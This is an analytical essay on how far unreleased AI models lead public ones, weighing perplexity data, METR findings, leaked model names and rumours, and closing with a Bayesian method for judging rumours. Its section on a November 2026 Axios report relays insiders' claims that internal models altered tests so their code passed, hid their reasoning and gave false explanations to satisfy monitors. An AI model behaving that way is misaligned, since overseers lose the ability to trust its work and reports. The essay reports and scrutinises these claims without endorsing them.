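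On 10 August Anthropic announced that an "unreleased research version of Claude" had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had raised the share of the zeta function's zeros known to satisfy it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) says the company didn't expect these techniques to lead to a full proof. Three months later Claude and Alpöge had one. Human help may explain some of the difference, so it isn't clear evidence of a much better hidden model. The person prompting Claude in the summer was not a mathematician and mostly sent encouragement. Alpöge had been planning an attack on the problem since he was a student and says he steered the work towards the right setting, although he also writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

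### How typical these leads are

Excluding the method behind reasoning models, the known leads range from about one month to seven, and half are two months or less. The sample is small and unusual, so it could overstate or understate the typical lead.

The cases probably overstate the typical lead because most of them are exceptional. Developers publicise an unreleased model when it has done something remarkable or when they think it too dangerous to sell. Routine updates that spend only three weeks in testing are rarely reported.

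Impressive results can also make a hidden model look further ahead than it is. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI said each of the ten problems Astra solved had cost under $2,000, but not how many others it had tried without success. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, adds that people gave the same problems to other models and found that many of the proofs had already been within reach. Some of Astra's apparent lead therefore came from OpenAI being the first to give these problems to a model.

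On the other hand, most of the starting dates are too late, since the developer must have had the capability before it used or announced it. Some leads also had no known end by early December 2026. If the model behind the 722 manuscripts is not GPT-6.2 Astra, its lead is still growing. The table also leaves out any model that a company has never mentioned, so it can't rule out a model kept secret for a long time. The next section covers anonymous employees' accounts of such models.

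Published estimates of unreleased models' general lead are rare. The best one draws on METR's investigation inside Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and included benchmark results for internal models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) noticed that two unreleased models on METR's chart have the same dates as public ones, and took each pair to be versions of the same underlying model. The unreleased versions score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress on the chart's trend of 29 points a year (1.65/29 of a year). This estimate depends on one reader's interpretation of the chart. Because it compares versions of the same model, it also doesn't show how far Anthropic's best internal model was ahead of its best public one.

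Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to the German version of METR's summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The summary says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

Multiplying a lead in months by the rate of progress gives an approximate lead in capability. At the documented rate of 14 ECI points a year, a lead of one to four months equals 1 to 5 points. At twice that rate, roughly what METR estimated for Anthropic, it equals 2 to 9 points. So if progress speeds up, unreleased models can get further ahead in capability even if companies release them as quickly as before.

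### What lengthens and shortens the lead

Safety testing accounts for much of the delay before release. It took up much of GPT-4's seven-month delay and stopped GPT-6.1 Astra from being released. Giving selected organisations access first makes ordinary customers wait longer. With Mythos Preview, it extended their wait from six weeks to fifteen.

Whether a pause in training lengthens the lead of unreleased models over public ones depends on which training stops. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models it was preparing for release, which delayed the release but left the internal models with the abilities they already had. OpenAI also temporarily held back its largest planned training run, which delayed the next internal model. If a company halts all training, its internal progress stops and public models can catch up.

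A company can benefit from a model without selling it, so it loses less by delaying release. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used Mythos Preview in July 2026 to find better attacks on cryptographic methods, including a digital signature scheme called HAWK. Willison puts the bill for tokens at $100,000. A model that speeds up AI research is even more valuable, because it helps build its successor. Keeping a model private also reveals less to competitors.

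Competition, however, gives companies a reason to release models sooner. OpenAI's o1 led the ECI for a little over three months, and GPT-6.2 Astra caught up with Claude Fable 5.2 within weeks. A company that keeps the world's best model unreleased for four months may find that a rival already sells one as good. It will have paid to train the model but missed the months when it could have charged the most for it. The two longest leads, for GPT-4 and for the first reasoning models, date from before 2025, when OpenAI had fewer close competitors.

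The rules of a share sale can affect when a company's staff may talk about new abilities. Anthropic's shares began trading the day before Alpöge announced his proof. He called the timing "horrible" and said "there was a constraint to respect". The proof had come together only a few days earlier, so the delay was short. Once a company is listed, however, shareholders may press it to turn new abilities into revenue quickly.

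### What perplexity measures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published some unusually direct evidence about its unreleased work. The essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's internal measurements of how well its models predict text. The measure, perplexity, applies to base models, which are LLMs that have finished their main training on text but have not yet been trained with human feedback or reinforcement learning.

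The calculation starts with the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". After reading the first three words, the model gives "chocolate" some probability p. The loss for that token is −ln p, so a token with a probability of 50% adds 0.69 and one with a probability of 1% adds 4.6. The average over all N tokens is

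L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(i)

which is called the cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity itself is e^L. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

OpenAI's main test set is a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki matches levels of log-perplexity with the abilities that appeared around them. The third column converts each level into e^(−L), the typical probability that the model gave to the right token:

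| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An upgraded model | 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
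| Next levels | 0.70 to 0.68 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

A difference of a few percentage points adds up over a long text. When the log-perplexity falls from 0.91 to 0.76, the probability of producing a given 1,000-token program exactly rises by a factor of e^150, or about 10^65.

The table describes the past well but doesn't help much in predicting what comes next. Pachocki says it wasn't obvious beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects more between 0.70 and 0.68, but according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he adds that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

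### What OpenAI's figures show

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, charts 13 released models since GPT-3.5 and one internal model, and fits two straight lines to the released ones. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

This does not mean that OpenAI's models have been getting more capable seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in log-perplexity, though they came out almost three years apart. Yet the best ECI score rose by about 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Much of that gain came from reasoning models, and Pachocki acknowledges that writing out a chain of reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity. Log-perplexity didn't reflect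 most of the progress from 2023 to 2025, and it may exaggerate the progress of 2026, when the ECI rose only a little faster than its earlier trend.

Some of the bend may also come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that, but reports that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new method produces 10% fewer tokens for the same code, a model that predicts the code exactly as well has the same total loss spread over fewer tokens, so its average loss per token rises from 0.91 to 1.01. Without a correction, this would hide real progress in the earlier years and make the later fall look steeper.

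OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation, although AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. *gw's Shortform* similarly suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up its initial training for about two years, then solved the problems and applied two years of accumulated improvements at once, using computing power that was already available. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but this explanation fits the timing and requires no secret breakthrough. It also implies that part of the acceleration was catching up and won't continue at the same pace.

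The internal model is the most relevant point on the chart for estimating OpenAI's lead. Mowshowitz describes a further gap between it and GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI had a better model in late November 2026, at least before reinforcement learning. The length of the lead depends on which trend we use to convert the gap into time. For example, a gap of 0.02 would be less than seven weeks at the new rate but eleven months at the old one.

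Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after initial training, but he sees drawbacks in using it to set limits. Readers can't tell from the two curves which company is ahead, because each company trains and tests on its own data.

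### Reporting on models before release

Pachocki published the figures to support a proposal. He wants developers to agree on common limits, measured partly by perplexity, that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He also wants shared standards for testing the most capable models before anyone uses them, including inside the company. Rules that apply only on release would not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research.

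California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already requires large developers to regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Those summaries are for officials, so they do little to help the public judge how far ahead an unreleased model is.

If companies had to report the log-perplexity of each new base model, outsiders would learn more, even if they could compare the figures only with earlier ones from the same company. The figures would still not reveal a breakthrough like the one behind reasoning models, which barely showed up in perplexity. A company could also stay within a limit on perplexity and make its models more capable through later training, so any such limit would need to include other tests.

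### The same kind of system, or a new one?

The developers' descriptions mostly suggest that these models were better LLMs. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 describes it as a transformer-style model trained to predict the next token. OpenAI credited its olympiad result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation while answering. Pachocki writes that the early work on reasoning unlocked pretrained models' ability to form their own chains of thought, so that method also began with an LLM.

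Anthropic's account of its unreleased research model doesn't mention the model's architecture, but it does describe how Anthropic used it. The model ran in Claude Code, an existing product, and produced 31 million tokens over two sessions. In the second, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which wrote Python scripts and checked one another's arguments. Only two copies developed the key mathematical ideas. Someone would use a public Claude model on a hard problem in the same way, though usually with fewer copies and for less time.

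Public accounts describe the abilities and risks of Mythos Preview, the two Astra models, the model behind the 722 manuscripts and the Claude version behind the Riemann proof, but none announces a new architecture. This is only weak evidence that the models don't have one, because leading companies have said little about their architectures since GPT-4 and would have good commercial reasons to hide a successful new one.

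Pachocki's chart provides better evidence, because OpenAI measured its internal model in the same way as GPT-3.5. He also puts the model that began answering open mathematical problems at about 0.76 on this scale. These systems are all trained to predict text, so they belong to the same paradigm, but they may not share an architecture. Log-perplexity can also be measured for a hybrid with state-space layers, and a better architecture is one possible reason for the steep fall since February 2026. But Cotra and colleagues found that fall in released models alone, so if a new architecture is responsible, OpenAI's customers have been using it for months without knowing.

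The method behind reasoning models comes closest to being a fundamental change that a company had before the public knew of it. OpenAI had the first convincing results about 14 months before the public could use such a model, twice as long as the lead for GPT-4. The method also produced the clearest jump above the ECI trend. But for most of that time, OpenAI had only a promising method, with no finished system to release. If a company is hiding something fundamentally different today, that work is more likely to be at a similarly early stage than ready for release.

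## How rumours of secret models have turned out

OpenAI's early work on reasoning also led to the best-known rumour of a secret AI breakthrough, about a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"). The rumour turned out to be partly true. Later rumours have a weaker record so far, and many are impossible to judge yet because nobody said exactly what would happen or when.

### Q*, November 2023

On 22 November 2023, five days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. One anonymous source said that some people at OpenAI thought a new model, Q*, might be a breakthrough on the way to AGI. The source added that, with a lot of computing power, the model could solve certain mathematical problems at the level of grade-school pupils.

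The sources seem to have known the company well, but they spoke during a fight over who should run it, and a frightening discovery would have made the board's decision easier to defend. Reuters had not seen the letter, and a person soon told The Verge that the board never received one. Altman, who was back in charge within days, wouldn't discuss Q* but called the story an "unfortunate leak", which suggests the project was real.

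Outsiders could already check some of this. GPT-4 had scored 92% on a standard test of school mathematics eight months earlier, so solving such problems would have been significant only if the model was much smaller or had learned in a new way. OpenAI had also published a related method in May 2023, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. A second network estimates the probability that each step of a solution is right, then multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. Five steps at 95% each give 77%, but if one of them is only 30% likely to be right, the score falls to 24%. The researchers solved 78% of a sample of competition problems by picking the best-scoring of 1,860 attempts at each.

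Most of the speculation about Q* started from its name. In reinforcement learning, Q*(s, a) is the total reward a system can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible from then on. A* is a well-known algorithm for finding the shortest route, so many people guessed that OpenAI had combined the two. Yann LeCun dismissed most of the talk as nonsense. He thought Q* was probably OpenAI's attempt at planning, which every leading laboratory was working on.

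In July 2024 Reuters reported that Q* had become a project called Strawberry, and in September OpenAI released o1-preview, nearly ten months after the first story. The link between Q* and o1 still depends on press reports, but it fits Pachocki's account that OpenAI got its first convincing results on reasoning in mid-2023. OpenAI had found something important, as the rumour claimed, and o1 brought a jump above the earlier trend. But o1 was an LLM with better training, neither AGI nor a threat to humanity.

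### Safe Superintelligence, August 2026

The most elaborate rumour of 2026 concerned Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Ilya Sutskever's laboratory. It grew out of Nvidia's announcement on 27 July that it would invest in SSI. Reuters put the amount at about $5 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that the deal would give SSI roughly ten times as much computing power. Nvidia said it had seen SSI's secret research and that the laboratory had reached significant milestones. Sutskever told Bloomberg, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up."

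Nvidia is a more credible source than most because it saw the research before risking a large sum on it. But it also sells chips, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggests that SSI will probably pay the investment back by buying them. Sutskever also described promising research that SSI had yet to scale up, which is far from a finished model.

In early August Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the laboratory planned to release its first model that month. An investor may well have heard this from the company, but he also gains if people are excited about it. There was already good reason to doubt the claim, because SSI wanted Nvidia's computer to scale up its research, and a month is hardly long enough to install it, train a large model on it and test the model. A smaller model, trained on the chips SSI already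 had, was still possible.

On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, posted that he had just got access to a new model, which he didn't name, and that it would be the most important release of the year. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, connected the post with SSI, partly because Casado's firm has invested in SSI. But the firm has also invested in OpenAI and Thinking Machines. Nine days after the post, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which went on to lead the Epoch Capabilities Index. Astra fits the post better than an SSI model that never appeared, but only the timing connects Astra to the post, and which model Casado meant remains unknown.

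Within a day, the press was describing how the supposed SSI model worked. Globes reported that experts believed SSI had found a way to update a model's weights while it reads a document. The closest thing to first-hand evidence was a post by a senior University of Toronto researcher, who claimed to have used a model from an unnamed, low-profile company. The model apparently had an unlimited context and knew everything the researcher had written in 15 years.

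Even if the post was serious, it doesn't support the experts' theory. A model with an unlimited context could read 15 years of writing without changing its weights. A model that could search the web or had trained on the researcher's published work might make the same impression. A better test of continual learning would be to tell the model a private fact, delete any stored notes, and ask for the fact in a new conversation the next day. Other people on social media claimed that SSI had already achieved superintelligence, but offered nothing anyone could test.

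SSI had released nothing by the end of August. In October, Singh could describe SSI's goal and funding but no model, and SSI appears to have released nothing by early December, so Baker's date was wrong by at least three months. It is still unknown whether SSI has made progress on continual learning.

### Andrew Curran's forecasts

Andrew Curran, a commentator who says he knows people at the leading laboratories, added to the SSI rumour on the day of Casado's post. He said that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. According to 凤凰网, he admitted that he had heard only unverified rumours but said that people who have followed AI for a long time can tell which ones sound true. However, a rumour also sounds true when it matches what people already expect. Sutskever had spoken publicly about systems that keep learning after release, so anyone could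 have guessed the same story from his interviews.

Eight weeks earlier, on 30 June, Curran had forecast that a company spun out of OpenAI had made a breakthrough in memory efficiency. The outcome is unknown. No such company is known to have shown a result that clearly fits, but the forecast is so vague that it is hard to disprove. "Memory" could refer to the space a model's weights take up on a chip, the growing store of keys and values, or what a chatbot remembers about its user, and former OpenAI employees have founded several AI companies.

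The nearest match is Inkling 2 Mini, a looped transformer released in November by Thinking Machines, the company founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. A looped network that runs 12 layers four times does as much computation as one with 48 layers but saves memory by storing only a quarter of the weights. Researchers had been publishing work on looped transformers for years before this release. If it counts as a success for Curran, almost any efficiency gain from any of these companies would have counted too.

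### Altman's bet on a new architecture

A rumour can also start from a remark that reveals no secret. In a talk in March 2026, Altman said, "I bet there is another new architecture to find", one that would be as big a gain as transformers were over LSTMs. He said he would look for such a breakthrough. Marcus, who quotes the remark, points out that Altman didn't claim to have found the architecture.

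Other people retold Altman's bet as news that a new architecture was on its way. They only had to drop the words "I bet" and "to find", and assume that OpenAI already had the architecture because Altman runs the company. Altman knows more than most people about what his researchers are trying, so his optimism is some evidence. But he also has to raise money for OpenAI, and he loses nothing if he is wrong, because his bet has no stake or deadline.

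Marcus reads the same remark as a retreat and as evidence that OpenAI had lost faith in its methods, because fourteen months earlier Altman had said that "we now know how to build AGI". Some people took the remark as evidence that OpenAI was close to a breakthrough. OpenAI had not announced a new architecture by early December.

### Leaked model names and a fake checkpoint

Leaked model names can be better evidence because they come from the systems of a company or its partners. Before a release, the company has to enter a new model's name in usage statistics, web pages and cloud catalogues, and outsiders can see some of these. In early November 2026 the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức described several such traces, along with a file that somebody had uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had confirmed any of the models at the time.

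| Trace | Date | What outsiders could check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gpt-6.2-astra" on usage pages for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool | 26 October to 1 November | Several users found it in their own accounts | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| "Mythos 5.5" hidden in the code of Anthropic's website | 1 November | The label had gone by the next day | Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November |
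| "claude-fable-5-5", which the open-source tool LiteLLM picked up from Microsoft's Azure catalogue | 13 October | No information from Azure confirmed it, and the entry soon disappeared | Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November |
| "burner22/numbat", supposedly a checkpoint of the next Mythos | By early November | Anyone could download and examine the file | It was a fake |

The Codex trace was the strongest because independent users could look for it. On one account's page, 80% of requests had gone to gpt-6-astra and 19.8% to gpt-6.2-astra, although the menu offered only GPT-6 Astra. The shares differed between accounts, so people guessed that OpenAI was testing a new model on some customers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* later used the leaked name. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives the release date, which was about three weeks after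 the start of the period shown on that page. If the page was accurate, some customers were using the new model weeks before OpenAI announced it.

Two separate traces pointed to version 5.5 of Anthropic's models, but the company released version 5.2 instead, as Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports. Anthropic may have changed the number, or the models called 5.5 may still be coming, though none had appeared by early December. The label on the website could also have been a mistake, since Anthropic was already selling a different model called Opus 5.5.

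The leaks were roughly right about the timing, but people could have guessed it from the gap between earlier releases. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days later. Another 84-day gap would have put the next release on 24 November, and it came on 9 November, 15 days earlier.

The claim about a Mythos checkpoint is the only one of these that outsiders could disprove straight away. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Those weights depend on the training data and a vast number of small adjustments, so nobody could work them out from a file name. But people found they could recreate the numbers in burner22/numbat from the file names alone. Whoever made it had probably used the names as starting points for a random-number generator, which always produces the same numbers from the same starting point.

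Some users also shared demonstrations that they said came from Fable 5.5, including a 66-second film with music and subtitles. A video is much weaker evidence than a file of weights, because viewers can't tell which model made it, how many attempts it took or how much a person edited it.

Even an accurate name is no evidence of what a model can do. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points more than its predecessor on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Fable 5.2 was more accurate than earlier models and about 20% cheaper than Fable 5.1, according to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*. These were useful upgrades to existing products. A model that a laboratory keeps for its own research doesn't need a price or a catalogue entry, so we can infer little about a company like SSI from the absence of leaked names.

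### The Axios report of 24 November 2026

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their newest models. Axios cited more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside the two rival companies, which makes the story unusually strong for anonymous testimony. One source may exaggerate or misunderstand, but so many are unlikely to have invented the same story. Some may also have had money to lose. Anthropic's shares had been trading for only five days, and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reports that they fell below their initial price before the market opened that day, but doesn't establish why.

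The main claim about capability in Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* is that the unreleased models are far more capable than the public ones. The sources said that these models had become difficult, and at times impossible, to control in tests. Part of the problem is that reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat. If a model is rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests, it gets the same reward for changing the tests so that the program passes as for fixing the program, and training reinforces whichever it did.

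According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the sources' other main concern was that models increasingly conceal their reasoning or give false explanations that satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Insiders also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only.

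The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026) adds the qualification that the internal models had not yet surpassed people in virtually every field. Some people on social media ignored this, including one commentator quoted by IBTimes UK who wrote that "the cognitive nuclear bomb is nigh".

Press accounts of the story include no benchmark scores, no estimate of the models' lead in months, and no names for the models that hid their reasoning. They also leave out how often a model gave a false explanation, which matters because one false explanation in ten tests is a very different problem from one in 100,000. It is unclear how many employees share these worries, and the most alarmed are probably also the most willing to talk to a reporter.

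Axios credited unreleased models with the Riemann proof and with OpenAI's hundreds of other proofs. These examples were already public, and they may not show that unreleased models are far ahead of public ones. A public version of Claude may have produced the Riemann proof, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released a week before the Axios story, may have produced the others.

Other evidence supports the weaker claim that labs have had unreleased models somewhat better than their public ones. Pachocki's perplexity chart suggests that OpenAI had something better than it was selling, and one reading of METR's chart puts two unreleased Anthropic models about three weeks ahead of their public versions. Neither chart shows that the internal models were far better.

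Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may slow down or hold models back even when this is costly. It had also delayed the initial training of a recent model to strengthen security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In the replies the press reported, neither company denied that the internal models are more capable or confirmed how large the gap is.

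The outcome is still unknown. If the internal models were far ahead in November and the companies release them, public scores should soon rise well above the trend. If the companies keep them private, outsiders may not find out for a long time.

### The record by type of source

Sorted by who made them, these fourteen claims had the following record by early December 2026:

| Type of source | Claims | Borne out | Partly borne out | Wrong | Unknown |
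|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous insiders, through news organisations (Q*, Axios) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Investors (Nvidia, Baker, Casado) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Commentators and social media (Curran's two forecasts, the Toronto post, claims of superintelligence) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Retelling of an executive's remark (Altman) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Names from companies' or partners' systems | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
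| File from an anonymous uploader | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The retelling of Altman's remark misreports what he said, so it counts as wrong even if somebody later finds a new architecture. Rumours about names were the most accurate, but they were also the least interesting. The largest claims, about superintelligence and continual learning, are all unresolved.

Counting fourteen claims also overstates the evidence, because six of them concern SSI or were linked to it within a few weeks. People who had read Baker's forecast were more likely to connect Casado's post with SSI, and both made Curran's remark seem more significant. The six may amount to only one or two independent pieces of evidence.

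Remembered rumours are also a biased sample. People still talk about Q* because o1 followed it, but they have forgotten most of the rumours that led nowhere. Suppose 200 rumours circulate in a year and 10 come true. If people later remember 8 of the true ones and only 5 of the 190 false ones, rumours will seem right 62% of the time, when the real figure is 5%. The bias can also work the other way, since hardly anyone remembers an accurate leak about a minor upgrade. To measure how reliable each kind of source is, somebody would have to record every rumour as it appears, with a deadline, and score them afterwards.

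## How to weigh a rumour against public evidence

Nobody has a scored record of past AI rumours, so readers have to judge a new one from other evidence. Bayes' rule shows how to combine it. The rule uses odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a reader should give the claim before hearing the rumour, and the posterior odds are the odds to give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of hearing the rumour if the claim is true, divided by the probability of hearing it if the claim is false.

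### A worked example

Suppose a post claims that Rowan, an invented laboratory, has a non-transformer system ahead of the frontier. Before the post, a reader gave this a 2% chance, or odds of 1 to 49. The reader judges that such a post is five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds therefore rise to 5 to 49, a probability of about 9%.

Two more posts then make the same claim. If all three were independent, the reader would multiply the odds by five three times, giving 125 to 49, or about 72%. But if the later two writers had only read the first post, they would have repeated it whether or not it was true. Their posts would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability would stay at 9%. If one of them had also phoned a Rowan employee, that post might have a likelihood ratio of 2, which would raise the probability to 17%.

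Repetition like this is normal in the press. Craig Silverman, in Columbia Journalism Review, found that news organisations often pass on rumours without adding any reporting and are inconsistent about following them up. In *Rumor Has It*, the finance researchers Ahern and Sosyura (2015) studied 501 merger rumours and found 2,142 articles about them, more than four per rumour. To find where each rumour started, they followed citations back to an article that cited no other outlet, then searched the week before it for earlier reports. Readers can trace an AI rumour the same way.

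### Setting the prior

The prior should come from how often such advances happen. Alexander's formula gives an advance as large as the transformer a 10% chance of arriving within a year, since 1/(9 + 1) is 0.1. If a company keeps such an advance secret for six months, the chance that some laboratory is holding one at any given moment is about 5%. Perhaps half of these systems would already beat the best public models, though that estimate is generous because the transformer's advantage took years to reach its full size. The chance that there is such a system at any laboratory, counting all of them together, is then about 2.5%.

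The prior for a rumour about one laboratory should cover that laboratory alone. If Rowan accounts for a fifth of the total probability, its prior is 0.5%, and the first post raises that to about 2.5%. The 2% prior in the worked example is therefore somewhat high, though someone who expects faster progress could defend it.

A famous name makes a rumour more vivid but no more accurate. Ahern and Sosyura found that 15% of the companies in merger rumours were on lists of the world's most valuable brands, compared with less than 1% of the companies that received bids. Rumours about well-known companies were also less likely to come true, which suggests that newspapers accept weaker stories when more people will read them. A laboratory with a famous founder probably attracts weak stories for the same reason.

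Of the 501 merger rumours, 33% led to a bid within a year. Rumours about the next iPhone did worse in the summer of 2011. *Of 74 iPhone rumors posted since July 24, 78% were bogus* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2011) gives the count from Stupid Apple Rumors, a website that tracked these stories on 130 sites. Neither figure can serve as the prior for a secret AI system, because mergers are common and Apple was bound to release another phone. But they do show that most published rumours can be wrong even when that kind of event is likely.

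### What makes a report strong or weak

The likelihood ratio depends on two probabilities, and people tend to think only about the first. These invented figures for four possible reports about Rowan all start from the 2% prior:

| Source | Chance of the report if true | Chance if false | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who has used the system | 20% | 1% | 20 | 29% |
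| Reporter with a good record | 25% | 5% | 5 | 9% |
| Investor in Rowan | 40% | 20% | 2 | 4% |
| Anonymous account | 30% | 25% | 1.2 | 2.4% |

If the claim is true, the investor is twice as likely as the engineer to talk about it. The investor's report is still much weaker evidence, because people who own shares in Rowan have a reason to praise it even if the claim is false. A statement against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence. If an engineer at a competing company admitted that Rowan was ahead, few readers would suspect them of promoting it.

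Access matters because a source who has it can be wrong in fewer ways. The engineer in the table could be lying or could have misjudged a demonstration. Someone who heard about the system at a party could also be repeating another person's mistake.

Track records also help if they cover similar claims. The most prolific reporter in the merger study, Dennis Berman of the *Wall Street Journal*, was right about 62.5% of his 24 scoops. That gives odds of 5 to 3, which are 3.3 times the odds for the average rumour. Differences between outlets look even larger. Quartz's *How to tell if a merger rumor will come true* lists Bloomberg at 80% and Reuters at 19%, but neither outlet had more than 38 scoops in the study, so luck could explain part of the difference. A journalist who is good at reporting mergers also may not be able to judge a neural network.

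Specific details make a report more credible when an outsider couldn't have guessed them. Ahern and Sosyura found that merger stories were more likely to come true if they mentioned a price, discussed possible bidders or described advanced talks, and less likely if they used words such as "maybe" and "appears". But details also give a claim more ways to be wrong. Only 15% of the rumours named the right bidder, and 8.4% both named the right bidder and came true within a month.

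Some rumours would circulate whatever the truth. For example, people expect a breakthrough after a large investment and start to find signs of one. A vague rumour about "a small laboratory" is even weaker evidence, because many laboratories could be its subject. Suppose there are 30, and each has a 10% chance per year of attracting a false rumour. The chance of at least one false rumour is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. If one of the 30 has the system and its secret has a 50% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one rumour rises only to 98%. The likelihood ratio is 1.02, so a rumour that "somebody has done it" is very weak evidence that somebody has.

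### When no other evidence appears

A system ahead of the frontier might leave other traces, such as large chip orders, an unexplained entry on a leaderboard, or employees who describe it to friends. Let s be the probability that a reader who looked would find such traces if the claim were true. If a false claim would leave no traces, finding none multiplies the odds that the claim is true by (1 − s).

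For a company that sells its models to the public, s might be 60%. The odds then fall from 5 to 49 to 2 to 49, a posterior probability of about 4%. A secretive laboratory has no customers, publishes little and may ask its staff not to discuss their work. If s is only 20% for such a laboratory, the odds fall to 4 to 49, a posterior probability of about 7.5%.

Secrecy can make s small but never zero, because Rowan still needs chips, electricity, investors and staff, and some of its staff will leave. If it has a 5% chance of leaving a trace each month, s is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, after one year and 71% after two. If no trace appears, the 9% falls to about 5% after one year and 3% after two. Setting s to zero would mean treating even ten years of silence as no evidence.

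Byrnes argues that hardly anyone would notice a brain-like system before its breakthrough. That is a reason to use a low s for early research, but the post about Rowan describes a system that is already ahead. Its owners would have many more reasons to use it, show it to investors or sell it.

### Why companies reveal good results

Economists have a theory of when silence should count against a company. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods at no cost will tend to reveal it. Suppose laboratories' systems range evenly from 0 to 100 in quality. If all of them stay silent, investors assume an average of 50, so every laboratory above 50 gains by proving its score. The average of the silent ones is then 25, so those above 25 gain by proving theirs as well. This continues until only the laboratories with the worst systems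 stay silent.

The result changes if disclosure is costly. Let the cost be c, on the same scale as quality, and let x be the quality at which a laboratory is indifferent between speaking and staying silent. If it speaks, investors value it at x, and it pays c. If it stays silent, they value it at x/2, the average of everything below x. The two are equal when

x − c = x/2, so x = 2c.

If the cost is 20, laboratories below 40 stay silent. If it is above 50, even the best laboratory stays silent, so investors learn nothing from its silence.

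Competition is a major reason for an AI laboratory not to disclose a result. If it proves that a new method works, rivals learn that the method is worth copying, even if they don't learn the details. Safety is another reason when a system could help attackers, or when announcing it would create pressure to release it. The benefit of disclosure may also be small, because a laboratory with billions of dollars and no product doesn't need to impress anyone this year. The theory also assumes that outsiders know the laboratory has something to disclose, and they don't know that about Rowan.

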